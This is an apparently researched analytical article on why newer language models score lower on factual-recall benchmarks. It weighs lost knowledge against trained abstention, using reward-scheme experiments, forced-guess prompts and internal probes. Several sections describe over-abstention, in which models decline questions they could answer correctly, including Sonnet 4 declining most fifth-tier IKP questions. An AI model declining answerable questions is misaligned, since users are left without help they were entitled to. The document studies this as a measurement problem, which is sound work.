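If a successor has lost a lot of knowledge, the loss should appear on more than one set of questions. Five of the pairs whose scores fell on IKP also appear in the March 2026 AA-Omniscience results. The next table compares them. It uses the versions without reasoning, except for the OpenAI pair, whose AA-Omniscience scores are for the high reasoning setting. The index figures were calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

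| Older → newer model | Change on IKP (points) | AA-Omniscience accuracy | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Sonnet 4 | −21.5 | 28.3% → 22.4% | −9 → −9 |
| DeepSeek V3 → V3.1 | −9.9 | 25.4% → 23.1% | −41 → −41 |
| o4-mini → GPT-5 mini | −8.7 | 24.6% → 24.0% | −36 → −17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku → Haiku 4.5 | −7.2 | 13.0% → 13.7% | −23 → −8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 2.5 Flash | −4.2 | 23.6% → 26.5% | −43 → −42 |

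Every drop is smaller on AA-Omniscience, and two become small gains. None of the five successors does noticeably worse on the index.

The Haiku result is the most surprising, because the IKP breakdown suggested that Haiku 4.5 had lost facts. On AA-Omniscience, it gave slightly more correct answers than 3.5 Haiku and far fewer wrong ones. That weakens the case for a general loss of knowledge but doesn't rule it out, because 3.5 Haiku's accuracy was only 13%, which left little room for a drop, and the two benchmarks cover different subjects. IKP's harder tiers consist largely of founding dates, places and computer scientists, while AA-Omniscience covers professional and academic topics. Haiku 4.5 could therefore know less trivia than 3.5 Haiku but more about law or software.

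Sonnet's score drops on both tests, so the drop is less likely to be just a quirk of IKP's questions. But it is almost four times as large on IKP, so the 21.5-point drop there is a poor measure of how much Sonnet 4 has lost in general.

### Contamination and prompts

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, normally raises scores. Newer models have had more opportunity to train on a published test, so contamination is more likely to hide a drop than to cause one. It can cause a drop if the older model trained on the questions and the newer model's developer filtered them out.

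SimpleQA's questions have been public since 2024, and IKP's since the study appeared. Li suggests generating a new set from different people and places, which would take a few hours of computing. Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of their original questions, chosen so that models scored about the same on them as on the full set. If a later model does much better on the public questions, it may have been trained on them. When v1.1 came out, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on public and private questions and found that they scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public ones. This is good evidence against widespread contamination, though one or two affected models might not be visible in the average.

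A prompt can change a model's score without changing what the model knows. AA-Omniscience tells models to give just the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but it doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. IKP asks for direct, concise answers and invites models to abstain only on its questions about computer scientists. If a successor loses accuracy because the prompt invites it to abstain, it may recover that accuracy under a prompt that requires a guess.

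The service that runs the model can also affect the score. Li cites a test by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, who found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs that differed statistically from those of the original weights. An apparent difference between two open models could therefore come from the companies hosting them.

### Comparing two models fairly

1. Use the same version of the benchmark for both models, with the same grader, and take the scores from the same date if possible. If the questions have changed, rescore both models on the ones that appear in both versions.

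2. Match the prompt and the reasoning setting. In the March results, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 56% on its high setting and 47% on its low one, a bigger gap than most of the drops between generations. Look for empty responses and failed requests before counting abstentions.

3. Write down the numbers of correct, wrong, partially correct and abstained responses, then calculate the score with penalties of 0 and 1. If the successor is behind on both, the scoring rule probably isn't the cause. If the order changes, report the break-even penalty.

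4. Count the questions that only the older model got right (a) and those that only the newer one did (b). The change in accuracy is (b − a) / N, with a standard error of roughly √(a + b) / N. If a is 300 and b is 261 on a 6,000-question test, the newer model is 0.65 points behind with a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference could be chance.

5. Read a sample of the questions that the successor lost and check the answers against a current source. Twenty or thirty should be enough to reveal a badly outdated key or a grader that dislikes the newer model's style.

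6. Repeat the comparison on a second benchmark with different subjects. A drop that appears on only one may still be real, but it should be described as a drop on that kind of question.

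## How training a model to say it does not know lowers its score

A more cautious successor can score lower than its predecessor without having forgotten anything. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering. That beats the 0 points for abstaining only if

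p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3, for example, the model needs to be more than 75% sure.

The table shows what happens when a model with fixed knowledge gets 100 questions and follows the rule at three different penalties. The model is 90% sure of its answer on 30 of the questions, 60% sure on another 30 and 20% sure on the other 40.

| Penalty (k) | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
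| 0 | 0% | 53 | 47 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 45 | 15 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 27 | 3 | 70 |

The model's accuracy falls from 53% to 27%, although its knowledge is the same in each row. Most benchmark prompts don't specify the penalty for a wrong answer, so the model applies whatever threshold it learned in training. A model that learned to behave as if k were 3 will score 27% even on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

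In the table, raising the threshold from 0% to 50% removes 32 wrong answers and 8 correct ones, so 20% of the dropped answers would have been right. Raising it from 50% to 75% removes only 12 more wrong answers along with 18 more correct ones, so that share rises to 60%.

The same calculation works as a rough check on real models. If only the threshold for answering changed between two generations, the fall in correct answers divided by the fall in attempted answers gives the share of dropped answers that would have been right. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini's accuracy was 2 points lower than o4-mini's and its abstention rate was 51 points higher. On that assumption, only about 4% of the dropped answers would have been right, so the newer model avoided far more wrong answers than it lost right ones. The true share could be higher, because the newer model may also have gained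 some facts that offset the ones it withheld.

In IKP's fifth tier, DeepSeek V3.1's share of correct answers was 29 percentage points lower than V3's, and its share of wrong answers was 12 points lower, so about 71% of the dropped answers would have been right. For caution alone to explain this, V3.1 would have to answer only when its confidence exceeded a threshold above 71%. That corresponds to a penalty of more than 2.4 points for each wrong answer, if a correct one earns one point. Such a strict threshold is possible, but V3.1 may also have judged its own uncertainty poorly or forgotten some facts.

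### The threshold needs accurate confidence

The worked example assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Without calibration, the same number of abstentions loses more correct answers. If the model declined 40 of the 100 questions at random, it would lose about 21 correct answers instead of 8.

Post-training, the stage that teaches a model when to abstain, can also damage its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI's paper on hallucination, by Adam Kalai and three co-authors, reproduces a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but its calibration was worse after reinforcement learning.

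A threshold also magnifies the effect of a small loss of knowledge on the score. Suppose a smaller successor is only 45% sure on the 30 questions where the older model was 60% sure, and is otherwise identical. If both models answer everything, the successor gets 4.5 fewer right on average. If both use a 50% threshold, the successor declines all 30 and gets 18 fewer right on average. The two proposed causes of a drop can therefore combine, and it may be impossible to attribute each lost point to one or the other.

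### Why ordinary benchmarks reward guessing

Kalai and his co-authors argue that models keep guessing partly because benchmarks reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will score higher than one that abstains.

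"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). The exception, WildBench, grades on a scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer rated fair that contains invented facts. OpenAI argues that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still penalise abstention.

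This is an argument about incentives, and the paper doesn't measure how much developers tune their models to these scoreboards. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA's questions and scored lower than its predecessor, so accuracy can't be the only thing developers aim for. But the argument explains why a model deliberately made more cautious would score lower on most published tests.

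The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and would state the penalty for a wrong answer. Inverting the rule above gives a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a threshold t. The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3. If two models followed such instructions equally well, differences in their default caution would no longer affect the comparison. It is an open question whether current models follow them.

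### How developers teach abstention

Leading labs publish few details about how they train their models, so the best evidence comes from researchers who trained small open models. These researchers mostly use two methods.

The simpler method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version called R-Tuning. They asked a model each training question 256 times. If it never got the answer right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then trained the model on the resulting mix of correct answers and "I don't know" responses.

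The other method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Their algorithm samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An abstention scores above the average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones, so training pushes the model towards abstaining when its chance of being correct is below 50%. With a two-way reward, abstentions and wrong answers both score −1, so training does not favour "I don't know" over a wrong answer.

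An indirect approach is to change the fine-tuning data, which ordinarily contains facts that the model never learned properly in pretraining. Imitating answers that contain them teaches the model to make confident claims it can't support. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed such claims from the data. They split each example answer into claims and tested whether the base model could recall them, using five questions per claim and two attempts at each question. A second model then rewrote the answers without the claims that failed this test, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

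They trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B base model, one on the original data and one on the rewritten data, and asked both for biographies of 500 people.

| Result | Original data | Rewritten data |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies declined | 4 | 252 |
| Claims supported by Wikipedia | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |

Both copies started from the same weights, so they had learned the same facts in pretraining. One produced half as many correct claims as the other, but it also produced fewer unsupported ones, roughly 2,000 compared with 9,000. A benchmark that counted only correct claims would give it half the other's score.

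### How many correct answers the training costs

Wei and colleagues compared the methods directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both already tuned as assistants, on one set of factual questions and tested them on four. The table shows average results when the models answered without retrieved documents. The abstention figures were calculated from the other two.

| Model and further training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
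|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, none | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen, two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The gap between the two reward schemes is the fairest estimate of how much abstention lowers accuracy, because the starting model, questions and algorithm were the same. Rewarding abstention separately lowered accuracy by 5.7 points for Llama and 10 points for Qwen. Most of the drops between generations on IKP are in this range. A developer could produce a drop of that size by changing the reward, without changing the model's size or pretraining.

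The two Llama versions that learned to abstain did so about equally often, but R-Tuning lowered accuracy by 12.2 points compared with the untrained model, while the three-way reward lowered it by only 1.1. The abstention rate alone therefore doesn't show how many correct answers a model has lost. Part of R-Tuning's effect may be unrelated to abstention, because Llama lost 7.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, even though that version attempted every question. Qwen lost only 1.4 points after the same kind of fine-tuning, so abstention better explains its 12.9-point drop under R-Tuning.

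In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while training two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, on about 8,000 medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If r is the reward for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The second column shows these thresholds.

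| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At the lowest reward for abstaining, the threshold equals the 25% success rate of a random guess among four options. Abstaining is therefore never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. At the highest reward, Qwen's share of correct answers was 12.6 points lower than at the lowest, and Granite stopped answering altogether.

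The models' starting accuracy probably explains much of this difference. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%. The threshold was 65%, so a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does better by always declining if its accuracy is below 65%, as Granite's was, and by always answering if its accuracy is above 65%, as Qwen's was. The same training can therefore lower a weaker model's score much more. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but a fall from 49% to zero is too large to be noise.

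Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach abstention. Before training, only 0.03% of Granite's responses to mathematics problems without answer choices were "I don't know." The algorithm therefore had almost no abstentions to reward, and the rate after training was 0%. Jha and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning.

### When abstention spreads to facts the model knows

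Over-abstention means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly. With R-Tuning, Qwen lost more than half of its correct answers, even though a question was labelled "I don't know" only if all 256 attempts at it were wrong. Under that rule, the training data almost never paired "I don't know" with a question whose answer the model could recall.

A likely reason is that the model learned a cruder rule than its trainers intended. It may have learned to decline questions that look like the ones it failed, such as those with an unfamiliar name, instead of checking whether it can recall the answer. The labels also go out of date, because what the model can recall changes during training. Wei and colleagues suspect this is why adding such labels to their three-way reward didn't improve the results.

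On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning version declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. Most of this loss probably came from training on factual answers, which damaged the model's mathematics so badly that the version with ordinary fine-tuning got only 16.3% right even though it declined nothing. The R-Tuning version was mostly declining problems it could no longer solve. With the three-way reward, the model declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, so training a model to abstain on factual questions doesn't have to make it abstain on mathematics.

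Becker and colleagues found a milder case. When their model declined to write a person's biography, the ordinary version had almost always made things up about that person. But on a second test with a wider range of subjects, the model also declined some well-known subjects.

Training can also teach a model to abstain in too few situations. In the 2025 study *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Trained abstention may therefore depend heavily on the prompt. On IKP, the questions about computer scientists invite abstention, so a successor could decline far more of them than its predecessor did and behave much the same on the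 rest.

### Newer models are not always more cautious

Newer models don't always abstain more than their predecessors. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that one important kind of training makes models abstain less. They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

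Two of the models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. They abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps. The reasoning often included doubts or a mention of something missing, but the final answer was still definite.

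Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on example answers and then on people's preferences mostly increased appropriate abstention, though not on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced appropriate abstention. This fits the threshold rule, because abstaining never scores better than guessing when only correct answers are rewarded. The two-way reward in the TruthRL experiments also reduced abstention, almost to zero.

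These results don't transfer directly to factual recall, because noticing that a question leaves out the dog's weight is a different skill from noticing that you don't know when a bridge opened. On the obscure facts in SimpleQA, OpenAI found that its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. AbstentionBench also relies on a small model to identify abstentions, whose labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

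Whether a new model becomes more or less cautious therefore depends on what its developer rewarded, and developers differ a lot. In the three hardest IKP tiers, Li found hallucination rates of 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini but 3–4% for the nano and mini versions of GPT-5. The rates were 89–97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and averaged 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. A successor can also become less cautious, as Grok 4.20 did.

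### Is "safety tuning" the right name?

Li labels the cause of such drops "safety tuning" and "RLHF conservatism" (caution learned from human ratings), but neither label follows from the data. IKP records whether a model abstained, not which part of its training made it abstain. Li's estimate that refusal policy accounts for most of the Sonnet drop also depends on the explicit assumption that Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as its predecessor.

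Training a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge would produce the same pattern. OpenAI describes its own efforts in these terms, and said in 2025 that, under its guidelines for model behaviour, expressing uncertainty is better than making a confident error. But training with human feedback doesn't necessarily make a model cautious. In the TruthRL experiments, it left Qwen's abstention rate almost unchanged at about 16% and raised Llama's only from 15% to 22%.

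Still, safety training could plausibly affect how models respond to factual questions. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism shared by both kinds of refusal in three open models and a retrained version of each. They wrote 213 sets of four similar questions. Each set had an unanswerable question, often about something fictional, an unsafe question, and a harmless counterpart to each that the models did answer. For each kind of refusal, they measured how the model's internal activity differed from its activity on the matching harmless question.

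The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They diverged more in the models' later layers. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. One trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

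This shows that the two kinds of refusal share some internal mechanisms, so training one could affect the other. It doesn't show that safety training made any commercial model decline trivia. The models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, and the unanswerable questions were about things that don't exist or can't be known, not obscure facts that a model might have stored. When Son and colleagues taught safety refusals before knowledge refusals, the models lost a lot of general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Teaching knowledge refusals first largely avoided this.

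The released IKP responses could help separate the two explanations. If safety training is responsible, the extra abstentions should be concentrated in questions about real people, where a model might have learned to protect privacy, and some replies should mention privacy or policy. If the developer trained the model to judge its own uncertainty, abstentions should become more common as questions get harder, whatever the subject, and the replies should express doubt. Sonnet 4's answer about the Hyakunin Isshu fits the second pattern, since it concerned a medieval poet and expressed uncertainty. A fair test would also need to remove the invitation to abstain or add it to every question.

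## Testing whether a model that declines still knows the answer

When a newer model declines a question that its predecessor answered correctly, it may still be able to give the answer or may have lost it. Several tests can help tell which. The easiest needs only responses already collected, and the hardest needs the model's weights, so it makes sense to start with the easiest and stop once the result is clear.

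### Comparing the models question by question

An evaluator can sort the questions the predecessor got right into those the successor answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, then count each group. The table uses invented numbers to show these counts for a 1,000-question test on which accuracy fell from 60% to 47%.

| | Successor correct | Successor wrong | Successor declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
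| Predecessor correct | 430 | 30 | 140 | 600 |
| Predecessor wrong | 25 | 95 | 130 | 250 |
| Predecessor declined | 15 | 5 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 470 | 130 | 400 | 1,000 |

The successor failed to give a correct answer to 170 of the 600 questions its predecessor got right. It answered 30 of them wrongly and declined to answer the other 140. Greater caution can't explain the 30 wrong answers, because the successor attempted those questions, but it could explain all, some or none of the 140 abstentions. If the successor had instead answered 140 wrongly and declined 30, caution would explain at most 30 of the lost answers, and the other tests would matter much less.

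The second row helps show whether the successor declines the right questions. The successor declined 52% of the questions its predecessor got wrong but only 23% of those its predecessor got right, as we would expect from a model that judges its own uncertainty fairly well. Similar rates in both rows would suggest poor judgement, a large loss of facts, or both.

Some of the 30 wrong answers may be noise, since the predecessor may have made lucky guesses and models don't always repeat their answers. Running the predecessor twice shows how many of its correct answers turn into wrong ones without any change of model. If 20 do, 30 is weak evidence of lost knowledge. Li ran the IKP questions at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, but notes that many providers don't guarantee identical answers even then.

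The comparison needs data that keep wrong answers and abstentions apart, as the responses that Li released do but the AIMS listing does not.

### Asking for a guess

The next step is to repeat the declined questions with a forced-guess prompt, asking the model for its best guess and telling it that wrong answers carry no penalty. If the model then answers correctly, it still knew the answers.

The research group Epoch AI documents the effect of such a prompt on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, which covers its own runs of the 1,000-question benchmark of that name. On 27 August 2026 the group began telling models that the task is "a guessing game, not a test", that there is no penalty for being wrong, and that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know". It chose this wording with an outside partner, Generality Labs, after trying nine instructions and the question alone on 12 models.

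When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the time, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new instruction cut the average decline rate from 15% to under 1% across the models that Epoch AI retested.

Accuracy on the bare questions was therefore a poor measure of what these models knew, because a model that declines 82% of the questions can't score above 18%, however much it knows. The corresponding limit was 36% for Sonnet 4.5 and 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

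Epoch AI retired its old scores and does not report accuracy before and after the prompt change. Its results show that a short instruction can make models answer, but not that the answers are right. If Haiku 4.5 had guessed wrongly on every question it used to decline, the abstention figures would be the same. Epoch AI has published its code, so others could run both prompts and measure the difference in accuracy.

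A few details can spoil a forced-guess test:

- Both models need the same prompt, because the predecessor may be withholding answers too.
- IKP's invitation to abstain on questions about computer scientists contradicts the forced-guess prompt and has to come out.
- The prompt may also change answers that the model would have given anyway. Accuracy on the questions it already attempted should stay about the same.
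- The grader should count "My best guess is 1938, but I'm not certain" as an attempt.

According to Epoch AI, the questions in SimpleQA Verified were partially filtered to be hard for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the benchmark could miss a real loss of knowledge between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model that guesses on hundreds of questions will get some right by luck. Suppose it declines a share d of the test and knows the answers to a share k of those questions. When pressed, it gets the known ones right, plus a share b of the rest by luck. Its accuracy on the declined questions, g, is then

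g = k + (1 − k)b

Solving for k and multiplying by d gives the hidden knowledge as a share of the whole test:

hidden knowledge = d(g − b) / (1 − b)

Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 64% of questions. If it got 20% of those right when pressed to answer, and a lucky guess had a 3% chance (the 20% and 3% are invented), the hidden knowledge would be 0.64 × 0.17 / 0.97, or about 11 points of accuracy. If the chance of a lucky guess were 10%, it would be about 7 points.

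The value of b depends on the question. Dates make up 22% of the answers in SimpleQA Verified and other numbers 19%, and both are hard to guess exactly. Countries are much easier: one of the hardest IKP questions asks which country contains the mountain Tadekho Hill, and a model could easily guess Canada. Of the 345 computer scientists in IKP, 62 work in computer security, so a model that always gave that field would be right 18% of the time and earn half a point each time.

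Hugging Face's SmolLM2, with 362 million parameters, scored 13% on IKP's fifth tier, almost as high as Sonnet 4's 15%. A model that small is very unlikely to know that many obscure facts, so lucky guesses or lenient grading probably account for most of its score. Two other tiny models scored 1% and 2%, so the effect of luck seems to vary a lot between models.

One way to estimate b is to shuffle the model's guesses among questions of one kind, such as founding years, so that each guess goes with a different question. The share that are still correct measures the luck that comes from naming common answers. This probably underestimates b, because a question can contain clues. The name "Universitas Imelda Medan", for example, suggests a university in Indonesia, which narrows the likely dates. A tiny model's accuracy on the same questions gives a second estimate that includes some of these clues.

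The exact value of b matters less when both models are pressed to answer the questions they declined. In the invented example, suppose the predecessor gets 18 of its 150 declined questions right and the successor gets 116 of its 400. Their accuracies rise to 61.8% and 58.6%, and the drop shrinks from 13 points to 3.2. Luck raises both scores by similar amounts, so correcting for it with b at 3% changes the drop only to 3.3 points. Abstention would then explain about 10 of the 13 points, and the other 3 or so might be lost knowledge.

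### Asking the same question many times

A model that scores 20% when pressed to answer may firmly know a fifth of the answers, or it may have a one-in-five chance of guessing each answer correctly. Only the first is knowledge in the ordinary sense, and a single run isn't enough to determine which is the case.

Repeated sampling can help distinguish knowledge from guessing. Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times at temperature 1, which allows answers to vary, and required more than half of the gradable responses to be correct. A model that firmly knew a fifth of the answers would pass on about 20% of the questions, while a model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt would pass on about 1%.

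Repeating a question is also useful without the forced-guess prompt. If a model declines an obscure question six times and gives the same correct answer twice, it probably has the fact stored and is close to its threshold for answering.

The disadvantage is the cost, which Calderon and colleagues put at about $500 for a full profile of one leading model, with ten questions per fact. Testing only the questions that the newer model declined would cost far less.

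Repeated failure is weaker evidence than repeated success, because a model can fail to retrieve a stored fact even in 1,000 attempts.

### Multiple choice

In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to recognise the answer, not retrieve it. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. If a model picks the right option for 70% of the questions it declined, it recognises about 60% of the answers, after the same correction for guessing as before.

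Calderon and colleagues gave each question three plausible wrong options and shuffled the four options so that the right answer appeared twice in each position over eight attempts. A model guessing at random would be right on more than half of its attempts for only about 3% of questions.

Their results show that recognising an answer can be much easier than recalling it. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, but 74% when the question reversed that order. With multiple choice, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, and nine did better on them. A newer model could therefore recognise an answer that it couldn't have produced. In that case, pressing it to guess would not recover the point it lost by declining.

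Further training can widen this gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters 150 invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". The models learned to judge whether an answer was correct before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher point.

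A yes-or-no test should also include false answers, and outdated ones where they exist. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models with a new answer to the same question, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

If a model that declined a question answers correctly when forced to guess, that is good evidence, after allowing for luck, that it kept the fact. If it guesses wrong, it may still have the fact but fail to retrieve it. A multiple-choice question can then help, because a model that can't recognise the answer among plausible alternatives has probably lost the fact. Recognising the answer, however, doesn't show that the model was withholding it when it declined.

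### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for signs of knowledge that its answers don't show. *Inside-Out* did this with three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then trained a probe to predict whether a proposed answer is correct. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity as it processes the question and the answer. They trained it on separate questions, so it couldn't memorise the test facts.

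The researchers paired correct answers with wrong ones and scored knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. They compared the probe's ranking with rankings based on the model's output probabilities, including the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. The probe's scores averaged 40% higher in relative terms.

When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer first.

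For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%. Repeated sampling therefore missed much of the model's hidden knowledge.

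These results come from small models that mostly gave wrong answers, so they are better evidence of retrieval failure than of withholding. The method could still help compare pairs of open models, such as Llama 3 and 3.1 or DeepSeek V3 and V3.1. If probes trained separately on each model ranked the correct answers equally well on the questions that only the newer model declined, the newer model would probably still hold those facts.

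The gap also varied a lot, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Two models that store the same amount of knowledge can therefore differ in how much of it appears in their answers, which makes probes less reliable for comparing successors built on different base models.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4

The largest drop on IKP, from 72.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 51.1% for Sonnet 4, shows how much the easiest test can establish. The table gives the fifth-tier results, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder. The shares are approximate because some answers earned half points.

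| Response | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77% | 15% |
| Wrong | 8% | 0% |
| Abstained | 15% | 85% |

Even without matching individual questions, the totals show that Sonnet 4 abstained on nearly all of the questions that its predecessor answered correctly and it did not. It kept at most 15 of its predecessor's 77 points, so it lost at least 62, and it gave almost no wrong answers.

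Sonnet 4's results in thinking mode also suggest that it knew more than it stated. Its fifth-tier accuracy rose from 15% to 34%, and its overall score from 51.1% to 57.4%. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they hadn't stored. Most of Sonnet 4's gain therefore probably came from facts it had already stored.

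Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, by contrast, fell by 11 points in thinking mode, to 61.6%. Li attributes such falls largely to more frequent abstention. If that is right, most of the drop does not reflect lost knowledge. The gap between the two models is only about 4 points when both use thinking mode.

None of this proves that Sonnet 4 was withholding the missing answers. A model that had lost those facts and was good at declining questions it couldn't answer would produce the same table. Li's revision also treats withheld knowledge as plausible but unproven.

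The drop in correct answers is also a little too large for caution alone to explain. On the fifth-tier questions, Sonnet 4's attempt rate was 70 percentage points lower than its predecessor's and its share of correct answers was 62 percentage points lower, so about 89% of the dropped answers would have been right. By the calculation used for DeepSeek V3.1, caution alone would require a penalty of almost 8 points for each wrong answer. As on AA-Omniscience, it seems at least as likely that Sonnet 4 judges its own uncertainty poorly or has lost some facts.

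The data also differ between versions of the study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 108 of the 200 fifth-tier questions (54%) in the first version but only 15% in the revision, while Sonnet 4's rate barely changed, from 88% to 85%. Li doesn't explain the difference. A new scoring rule can't change how often a model declined, and the revision removed only 89 questions across all the tiers, too few to account for the drop. Li may have run the older model again under different conditions, but that is a guess.

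The discrepancy changes the size of the loss to be explained. If we work back from the first version's scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered about 40% of the fifth-tier questions correctly and Sonnet 4 about 12%, so the loss would be about 28 points instead of 62.

Forcing Sonnet 4 to guess on the questions it declined would largely settle whether it still knows the answers. Li lists the recovery of such answers among the study's open questions. The test would be small, because Sonnet 4 declined only about 160 of the fifth-tier questions that remain in the revised set, and it wouldn't require access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose responses Li has released. Sonnet 4 should get about three-quarters of the questions right if it still knows everything its predecessor did, but do little better than chance if it has lost the facts. Assuming a 3% chance of a lucky guess, a score of 40% would mean that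 withheld answers account for about 32 of the 62 missing points.

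## How many facts a smaller model can hold

If a newer model still can't answer when pressed to guess, the reason may be that it is smaller than its predecessor. To judge whether size explains a particular drop in recall, we need to know how many facts a given number of parameters can hold and how far accuracy falls with fewer parameters.

### What a fact costs in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, or 3 bits. In general, picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits.

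Li gives the example of the year in which an institution opened. If it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 options, and storing the answer takes about 9 bits. Other knowledge may narrow the range, but it can't determine the exact year, so the model has to store that year.

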